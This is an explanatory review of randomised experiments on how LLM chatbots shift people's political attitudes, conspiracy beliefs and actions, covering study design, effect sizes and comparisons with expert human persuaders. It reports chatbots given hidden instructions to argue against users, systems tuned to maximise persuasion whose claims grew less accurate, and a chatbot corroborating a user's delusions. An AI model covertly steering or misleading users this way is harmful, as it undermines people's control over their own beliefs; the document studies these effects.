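# Experimental evidence on how AI systems change human beliefs and behaviour

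## What it takes to show that an AI system changed someone's mind

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Since 2023, researchers have run randomised experiments with these systems, some with tens of thousands of participants, to test how they affect people's opinions, factual beliefs and actions.

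A claim that AI can change what people believe may rest on such an experiment, on a guess about future systems, or on both. *Can AI persuade us?*, a University of Bath policy article by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, cites evidence that attitude changes after talking with an AI can last for weeks. It also suggests that the main risk may lie in the scale and speed at which AI can produce content. Researchers observed the attitude changes in participants, but the point about scale is an inference about whole societies.

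A measured effect is a difference in beliefs or behaviour that researchers attribute to an AI system by comparing randomly assigned groups. An extrapolated claim is a statement about what AI can or will do to people, inferred from benchmarks, trends, analogies or arguments rather than observed in people under the conditions it describes.

A single paper can contain both measured effects and extrapolated claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with LLMs instructed to persuade them. One measured effect was that people who talked with a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up 11.76 points closer to the AI's side, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had no persuasive conversation. The team also fitted a line through the results for models of different sizes and projected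 that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the largest then available would add another 1.59 points. This claim is extrapolated from data, since no participant had talked with such a model. Other extrapolated claims rest on argument alone, such as the warning by Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, that widespread, highly persuasive AI could contribute to people losing control of their own future.

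### Why the comparison has to be random

A chatbot changed Anna's view of a tax if, without the chatbot, she would now hold a different view. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, puts this in symbols. Y(1) is Anna's opinion if she talks with the AI, and Y(0) is her opinion if she does not. The effect on Anna is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she either has the conversation or does not.

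Random assignment avoids the problem for groups. If a computer randomly decides who talks with the persuasive AI, then people's politics, mood and trust in technology don't influence which group they land in. The average opinion in the control group (the people who get no treatment, or a harmless substitute) therefore estimates what the AI group's average would have been without the AI, and the difference between the two averages estimates the average effect. The groups don't have to be identical. One may contain more sceptics by chance, but such differences even out over repeated random assignments, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be in any one assignment.

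Asking the same people before and after a chat, with no control group, gives weak evidence that the chat changed their minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, kept those who rated it at least 50 out of 100 for likely truth, and had an LLM argue against it. In their second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who had this conversation and by 1.4 points among those who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs. Regression to the mean would produce a fall like the one in the control group. When researchers select people for a high score, some of them happened to score unusually high that day, and they drift back when asked again, whatever happens in between. The researchers needed the control group to establish that this drift was small.

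Usage logs offer far more data than experiments but a worse comparison group. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential", such as a chatbot endorsing a user's persecution narrative, in fewer than one in a thousand. This helps establish how often risky exchanges occur, but it doesn't measure how far they changed any user's beliefs. Surveying the users would not fix the problem, because people who bring a persecution narrative to a chatbot already differ from other users, so a difference in their beliefs might not be due to the chatbot.

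Statistical adjustment may not remove such differences. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook and tried to reproduce the results without the control groups, by comparing users who had seen an ad with similar users who had not. They could adjust for over 5,000 facts about each user. For early outcomes such as page views, the experiments gave a median increase of 29%, while the better of the two adjustment methods gave 83% and the other 173%. Facebook's delivery system picks people who are likely to respond, and the researchers could not correct for that selection with the data they had. With chatbots, users do much of the selecting themselves, and there is no obvious reason to expect this to be easier to correct for.

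Case reports are even further from measuring an effect. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. The drug use behind his diagnosis can also cause delusions, and we can't know how his would have developed if he had taken the drugs but not used the chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of delusions associated with AI, concludes that no reported case has established causation, since the AI may have triggered the illness, amplified it, or merely supplied material for it. Case reports can still alert doctors to possible effects worth testing.

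### Reading the size of an effect

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask 2,000 people how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that their city should ban cars from its centre. A random half then talk with an AI that argues for the ban, and the rest talk with the same AI about cooking.

| Invented example | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues for the ban | 40 | 52 | +12 |
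| Control (cooking) | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The effect is 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points (pp), where a percentage point is one unit on the 0 to 100 scale. The effect is not 12 points, because the control group also moved by 2, perhaps after the first question made them think.

To compare a 10-point effect with one from a study that used a five-point scale, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the answers in a sample are. If the SD is 25, the effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 SD. In a more like-minded sample with an SD of 20, the same 10 points would be 0.5 SD, so a larger effect in SDs doesn't necessarily mean that people's views changed more. The result also depends on which SD researchers use. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 10.9 points in the main treatment. The SD was 15.6 before the chat, when everyone had to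 score in the top half of the scale, and 24.6 after it. The team divided by the average of the two SDs and got 0.54, but dividing by the earlier SD would have given 0.70.

An average change of ten points also doesn't show whether everyone shifted slightly or a few people reversed their position. In the second conspiracy experiment, most treated participants who began above the midpoint still leaned towards believing afterwards, but 23.1% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

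Every such estimate comes with a confidence interval. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true effect. In the invented example, with 1,000 people per group and an SD of 25, the interval runs from about 7.8 to 12.2 pp. With 100 people per group, it would run from about 3.1 to 16.9 pp, which includes both modest and very large effects. When a study reports "no difference", the width of the interval matters more than that conclusion, because a wide interval can still include a large effect.

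Researchers who can analyse their data in dozens of ways will find something striking by chance. To guard against this, many now preregister their studies, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect any data. They label any analysis they think of afterwards "post hoc". In one post hoc analysis, Costello and colleagues found that the AI reduced women's belief by 8.3 points more than men's, a result that easily passes the usual statistical threshold (p = .003). They then looked for the same difference in three other experiments of the same type and found it in none.

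### In a survey and in ordinary life

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which recruited participants answer questions before and after an assigned task, such as chatting with a persuasive AI. In field experiments, people encounter the AI system in ordinary or near-ordinary use. The two methods can produce different results. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* cites a study by Boas and colleagues, who gave voters information about corruption and found very different effects on support for incumbents in a survey experiment and a field experiment in the same setting.

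*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) combined both designs in one study of 3,160 American voters' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, some participants used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified assistant, and a random part of that group then had one openly persuasive conversation inside a survey, while the control group chatted about autumn. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. When the team recoded one question as a yes-or-no ballot, the share of people on the AI's side shifted by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9), respectively.

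The 21 pp figure measures the effect of a persuasive conversation when one takes place, while the 1 pp figure measures the effect of having access to a slanted assistant, averaged over everyone who was assigned one (an intent-to-treat effect), including the 40% with whom it never raised the subject. Neither design is fully realistic. A survey experiment can also understate the risk, because participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a familiar assistant can return to a theme for months. Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so their field experiment only approximates ordinary use.

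### What can still go wrong

Even in a randomised experiment, participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This risk seems high when an AI has just spent ten minutes arguing for one side. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs with over 12,000 people and told a random portion of them the purpose. This did not change the effects, and on average neither did offering participants money to confirm the hypothesis. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the later evidence and also judge the likely impact to be limited. The five designs were ordinary survey tasks, such as reading a news article, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. For more direct evidence, Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI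 would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so a smaller distortion could have gone undetected.

Dropout can undo randomisation. If the people whom the AI irritates most leave, those who remain will look more persuaded. Dropout rates are often low. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment. But in the second experiment of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which tested warnings about persuasive chatbots, 7.9% of the control group and 11.6% of one warned group left early. Differences in dropout between groups matter most. In the second conspiracy experiment, 5.1% of the main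 treatment group dropped out, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers therefore reran the analysis with every dropout counted as unchanged, and still found an effect of 12.5 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) uses a stricter check called Lee bounds. It removes some of the most persuaded people from the group that kept more of its members, then repeats the analysis removing the least persuaded instead, to see how much the estimate could change. The AI's advantage over human persuaders remained.

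Most of these studies also pay for participants' attention. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is the difficult part of persuasion, and payment removes that difficulty. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had to send only two messages to be paid and stayed for seven turns on average, which suggests real interest once a conversation had begun but does not show that they would have started one unpaid. Some recruits are completely inattentive or are bots. The AI literacy researchers removed 312 of 2,361 recruits from their first experiment after checks for both.

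Results may also not hold for topics and models other than those tested. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and an effect on abortion might well be smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues spread their conversations over 707 issues, so a single unusual topic is much less likely to explain their average. But no experiment can include models that don't exist yet. The newest models Hackenburg and colleagues tested dated from May 2025 or earlier, and the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, a paper from November 2026, used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Newer and larger models did not always persuade better, so older results are not necessarily a lower bound for newer models. GPT-4.5, for example, moved people's views by 10.51 pp, less than the smaller GPT-4o.

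### What kind of influence, and on what

This field often uses "persuasion" as Simon defines it, to mean changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation means changing someone's mind or conduct by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for both and call the honest kind "rational persuasion", so readers should check which sense a paper uses. They also concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The stealth assistant is also hard to classify, because its users could weigh each argument but did not know that it had been told to take the other side.

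A shift of 10 percentage points could come from either kind of influence, so researchers have to vary the method to tell which one caused it. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points instead of 10.9, which is good evidence that the original effect came mainly from argument.

The term cognitive security arose from concern about influence that bypasses judgement. Steinhardt (2026), in *cognitive security as an ai safety cause area*, defines it as people's ability to keep control over their beliefs and actions. The term also covers research on measuring and protecting this ability. This field is young, and *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* (2026) describes it as ad hoc and fragmented.

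Studies also differ in which outcome they measure. A belief is about what is true, such as whether the moon landings took place. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as basic income. An intention is a plan to act, and an action is something a person actually does. Most experiments measure only beliefs and attitudes because a slider on a screen can record them. The ballot figure from Velez and colleagues is an attitude recoded as a hypothetical vote. By contrast, the last of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured an action, though a small one, by having participants decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children.

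Even if AI shifts attitudes on average, and attitudes shift behaviour on average, it does not follow that AI shifts behaviour. EGAP explains why. Suppose a conversation changes only men's attitudes, while a change of attitude alters only women's behaviour. Both links hold on average, but the conversation has not changed anyone's behaviour.

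## Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports a survey experiment that tested how persuasive 19 LLMs were with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues.

Participants began with a short writing test, which screened out people who could not manage a typed discussion. A computer then picked one issue at random for each participant. They rated their view of it from 0 to 100 on three questions, whose average is steadier than any single answer, and also explained their view in their own words.

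The team then randomly assigned each person to talk with a persuasive AI, read a persuasive message or join the control group. For each AI conversation, they also randomly chose the model, its persuasion strategy and whether it received personal information about the person. They could therefore estimate the effect of each factor from the same set of conversations.

The conversations ran for two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, participants answered the three questions again, gave reasons for any change and rated the conversation.

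The researchers calculated the effect by comparing the groups' second ratings, adjusting for the first ones. They adjusted mainly to narrow the confidence interval, since much of the variation in people's final opinions comes from differences in their initial opinions.

This design measures what people think minutes after hearing only one side of an argument. Measuring how long the change lasts requires follow-up surveys.

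### Talking compared with reading

To test whether chatbots persuade people only through the arguments they write, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants talk with a model and others read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model. Conversation moved people 2.94 percentage points further than the message with GPT-4o (41% more persuasive) and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more persuasive). These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of conversation.

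By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found in two studies on controversial American issues that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the British experiments were much larger and a smaller study can easily miss an advantage of three points.

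The reason conversation works better is less clear. A nine-minute exchange contains far more text than a 200-word message, so people who talked with the AI also received more arguments. To isolate the effect of the back-and-forth, researchers would have to compare a conversation with a static text of the same length and content.

### Training, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether changing a chatbot's training, its instructions or the information it has about the user would make it more persuasive.

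The researchers tried two kinds of post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. In the second, they trained a reward model, a separate AI, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

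The reward model made the open-source Llama models 2.32 pp more persuasive. Fine-tuning added only 0.26 pp, which could be due to chance. The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. This matters for policy because people can run small open models on their own computers, where the safeguards of companies such as OpenAI do not apply.

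Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, which made no detectable difference in one study and added 0.80 pp in another, for a weighted average of 0.63 pp. The team suggests that these models produce similar drafts, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. The companies' own post-training may matter more. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. OpenAI does not publish enough about its training methods for outsiders to tell what made the difference.

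The team tested eight prompts. The most basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective one told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, and produced an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before making a case) did worse than the basic prompt, although earlier persuasion research supports both techniques. A chat limited to ten turns may be a poor setting for deep canvassing, because drawing out the listener's views leaves fewer turns for arguing.

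Many researchers had expected personal data to make a large difference. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain why in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Most scholars agree that microtargeting (fitting a message to an individual or group) can persuade, but profiling people and writing each of them a separate message used to take a lot of work. LLMs could remove that obstacle. Salvi and colleagues also note that microtargeting helps only if different people respond differently to the same message, and that other researchers dispute that they do.

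Hackenburg and colleagues personalised their chatbots in three ways. They put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, ideology and party. Averaged over all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 percentage point in any study. Argyle and colleagues also found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

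These results are strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot can use a demographic profile to find the one argument a person can't resist. Adapting to the listener may still help, because chatbots without a profile could also read and respond to what the user typed, so the experiment measured only what the profile added. None of the chatbots had months of private messages to draw on, as a long-used assistant might.

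The team also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, making each prediction from data that excluded that conversation. In those conversations, the AI shifted people's views by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's side, the effect was 26.5 points. The chatbots' claims were also less accurate in these conversations.

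### Presidential candidates

Few people have thought hard about most of the 707 policy issues, so large shifts in opinion on them may not be very surprising. Opinions of presidential candidates should be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025).

For the American experiment, the researchers recruited 2,306 citizens before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to talk with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They told the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the participant's views, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, press release, 2025). Each conversation had three rounds, and the chatbot tailored its arguments to the participant's stated preferences (Vargiu and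 Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, commentary in *Nature*, 2025). The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki), and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the national results for people who initially opposed the AI's candidate. The Massachusetts figure comes from *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025).

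| Vote | Participants | Shift among people on the other side (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.51 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points |
| Massachusetts, psychedelics | about 500 | nearly 15 points when the AI argued for legalisation |

Chatbots had a weaker effect on people who already favoured the candidate. Some of this difference is to be expected, because someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can move up by only 10 points.

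The Spokesman-Review reported that about one in ten voters in Canada and Poland said the conversation had moved them from not supporting the AI's candidate to supporting that candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States. These figures are self-reported.

The countries differ in so many ways that the experiments can't explain why Americans' opinions shifted less. One plausible reason is that, by the autumn of 2024, American voters had already heard most of the arguments about Trump, so a chatbot had less to add. The Massachusetts result fits this explanation, since opinion on psychedelics is less settled and less partisan. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* also notes that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

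Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That comparison uses the larger of the two American results. The pro-Trump chatbot's 1.51-point shift would be only about one and a half times the effect of an advert. The comparison is also between an advert and a conversation that researchers paid people to have, which Petrova says lasted roughly six minutes. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign adverts.

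The election experiments also provide some of the best evidence on why the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers stopped the AI from using facts and evidence, its effect fell by more than half, according to Petrova. Conversations about policy persuaded people more than conversations about the candidates' personalities.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

Until 2025, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared LLMs directly with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 SD in the LLMs' favour, which is indistinguishable from zero.

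This result is now mostly of historical interest. The team stopped searching for studies in May 2025 and covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of their 12 estimates came from single written messages rather than conversations. The individual results also varied far more than chance would produce, so the average of zero may combine settings in which AI did better with others in which it did worse. Model, format and topic did not explain a significant part of this variation when each was tested alone, but with only 12 estimates the tests had little chance of detecting a difference.

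The human persuaders in such studies were often crowd workers or people who had written ordinary campaign messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for much better ones for *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which they revised in November 2026 and retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated one of ten British policy stances, such as raising the state pension age or keeping the monarchy. They then had a typed conversation with an AI or human persuader, without being told which. The control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all using the facts-and-evidence strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

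The researchers chose skilled human persuaders and gave them considerable help. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. All the experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

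| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect against control | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random laypeople, so skill clearly helped, but they still achieved less than two-thirds of the AI's effect. The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Its lead was larger among people initially more opposed to the stance.

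Some individuals could be more persuasive than the AI even if humans on average were not, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human's effect separately. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. However, debaters in the first study averaged fewer than 20 conversations each, which made their individual estimates uncertain. The method pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average, making outstanding performers look more ordinary. When the team removed this correction, three estimates were significantly above the AI's average. About 16 would be expected by chance alone, so there is still no sign of a human who could reliably beat the AI.

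The conditions favoured the AI in some respects. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, but this also prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared paragraphs, as a campaigner ordinarily could. Human persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply. Canvassers usually work by voice or face to face, where rapport may count for more than in a chat window. The experiments paired people only with strangers, so they do not test whether a friend or a family doctor might do better than any of these experts.

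### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a second study to test whether this difference explained the AI's lead. They tried to improve the humans' performance and also restricted the AI.

The researchers built a coaching tool for the human debaters, and 43 of them returned and spent eight hours with it. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, and the interval (−0.5 to 2.5) includes no improvement. The AI still led them by 4.1 pp.

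For the AI, they imposed a human pace. A delay of about 92 seconds before each message was easy to arrange, but length was harder, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely. The team therefore reset the requested length every day to correct for earlier errors. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the conversations already collected, the new target was

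target = (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

Suppose the goal is an average of 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations. To bring the overall average to 51, the new target for the remaining conversations is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words.

With both limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 to 0.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI without the limits beat the AI with them by 4.2 percentage points.

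This is strong evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it writes and how quickly. It also counts against the idea that these models have discovered a rhetorical trick unknown to humans, since such a trick should still give them an advantage in 51-word messages. Even with these limits, the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world after two rounds of preparation. The test can't separate the effects of length and speed because the researchers restricted both at once. Testing long but slow replies would show whether the delay matters.

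### The information-density explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive mainly because its longer replies have room for more facts. They measure the amount of factual content by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims and the throttled AI about 12.

Several results support this explanation. In a linear fit across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). Throttling lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

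The 2025 experiments support the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the facts-and-evidence prompt led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. The reward model increased the number of claims most in the open models, where it also increased persuasion most.

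The R² of 0.89, however, describes 13 averages, most of which cover hundreds of conversations. Averaging removes nearly all the differences between individuals, so the figure does not mean that counting claims would predict 89% of the variation in how far individual people change their minds. In the 2025 data, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between conditions, or 75% among commercial models alone. The correlation across prompts in those data was 0.76, but the interval, from 0.05 to 0.99, is consistent with almost any positive correlation.

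The researchers randomly assigned prompts, models and word limits, but not the number of claims, so the experiments do not isolate the causal effect of making more claims. An instruction to use facts may also make a chatbot sound more confident or better organised, and a limit of 51 words removes examples, explanations and answers to objections along with the facts. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by banning them, and the chatbots kept some of their persuasive effect.

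The number of claims alone doesn't explain the debaters' results. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that debaters went from roughly 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The throttled AI made about 12 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues relate persuasion to the logarithm of the claim count, so the gain from extra claims should depend on the ratio between the two counts. Going from 12 claims to 37 made the AI 4.2 pp more persuasive. The difference between the debaters' 4 or 5 claims and the throttled AI's 12 is nearly as large on that scale, yet the AI only tied with them.

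The team's regression gives weak evidence of the same thing. When they included the throttled AI and held the number of claims constant, humans were 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI (95% interval −0.1 to 3.0), although this could be chance. Perhaps good debaters choose better facts or use each one more effectively. Information density can't fully explain what makes someone persuasive, but it could still explain most of the gap between humans and an unrestricted AI, which makes about eight times as many claims as a coached debater.

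The most important open question may be how people process all these facts. Hölbling and colleagues summarise a standard theory in psychology, the elaboration likelihood model, in which people can change their minds by thinking through arguments or by relying on cues such as the credibility of the source. Someone who reads 37 claims in 14 minutes might weigh them and find the case convincing, or might check none of them and conclude that a side with so much evidence must be right. The first would be persuasion in the strict sense, while the second is closer to manipulation, particularly if some of the claims are false. Petrova writes that the volume of evidence seemed to overwhelm people's ability to argue back, but counting claims can't establish that. Researchers would need to find out what participants did with the claims, for example by testing whether weak facts persuade as well as strong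 ones.

### Whether people argue back

In *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and a colleague describe experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In fact, an LLM wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

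People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to beliefs about whether an AI can be persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said that it has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in advance. There is little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind, but people who don't argue their side may also defend it less in their own minds, which leaves them more open to the other side.

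Both groups faced the same persuader, so its skill and information density can't explain the difference. Tomaino's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which makes it hard to compare with the gaps between AI and human experts. Few people care deeply about when to exercise, so the effect may not hold for a topic like immigration, where people may defend their views no matter who challenges them.

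Research on more strongly held beliefs has found little sign that the AI label matters. In an experiment with 955 people, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs over two rounds of chat. It reduced belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. Researchers writing in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* likewise found little evidence that the AI's identity drove its persuasiveness. They explain that if people were persuaded because they saw AI as objective, the effect could fade as attitudes to AI changed. If the messages themselves are persuasive, almost anyone can use them, including to spread falsehoods.

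Persuasion can still depend on whether people trust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) had ChatGPT argue for the consensus among economists in three-round conversations with people who held common misconceptions. It found ChatGPT less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. So labelling a source as AI could make people less inclined to argue in one setting and more suspicious in another.

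Tomaino's explanation also makes the throttling test harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking with a human or an AI, but a 294-word reply that arrives in under a second is a strong clue. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like. The AI may therefore have lost some of its advantage because people argued back more once their partner seemed human, rather than because it gave fewer facts. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying both the number of claims and whether people believe their partner is human, then measuring how often they argue back.

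## Moving people toward true and false beliefs

If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts, they should be more persuasive when arguing for true claims. But they may not be, because listeners can rarely check a claim during a conversation, and an AI that is free to invent evidence can always produce more. To test whether true claims are more persuasive, researchers have mostly used conspiracy theories, because many people believe them and nearly all the ones participants name are false.

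### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The experiments in *Just the Facts* used the basic design of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). In that study, an AI summarised each participant's theory and evidence in a short statement, which the participant then rated. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of chat, responding to the reasons the participant had given. A control group discussed an unrelated topic.

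Belief in the conspiracy theory discussed in the chat fell by roughly 20%, and the drop was still present two months later. The 20% is relative, so someone who started at 80 would end at 64, still on the believing side of the scale. Belief in conspiracy theories that the chat had not covered also fell.

Influential theories held that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence. The team suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too weak and too generic to answer each believer's own reasons. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) calls the paper a very important methodological advance because earlier research on corrections had to rely mostly on static material.

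In June 2026, *Science* issued an editorial expression of concern, a warning to readers that stops short of a retraction, about the article it had published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two problems. The screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and a merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors had reported both problems to the journal.

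Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190, but the team still reports a reduction of about 20% and an effect after two months. Their recalculation is not independent evidence, though. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments of their own at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

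The AI Trials Observatory (Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, November 2026) reports a pooled estimate of 0.45 SD over nine trials on conspiracy beliefs. Individual studies have given much larger figures, such as 0.79 and 1.15 SD for the two 2024 experiments and 0.88 SD for the second experiment in *Just the Facts*. Part of this difference could be due to which SD is used to standardise the effect. The 0.88 figure is an effect of about 13 points divided by the narrow SD before the chat. Dividing by 24.6, the SD after the chat in that paper's first experiment, would give about 0.53.

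### Removing one ingredient at a time

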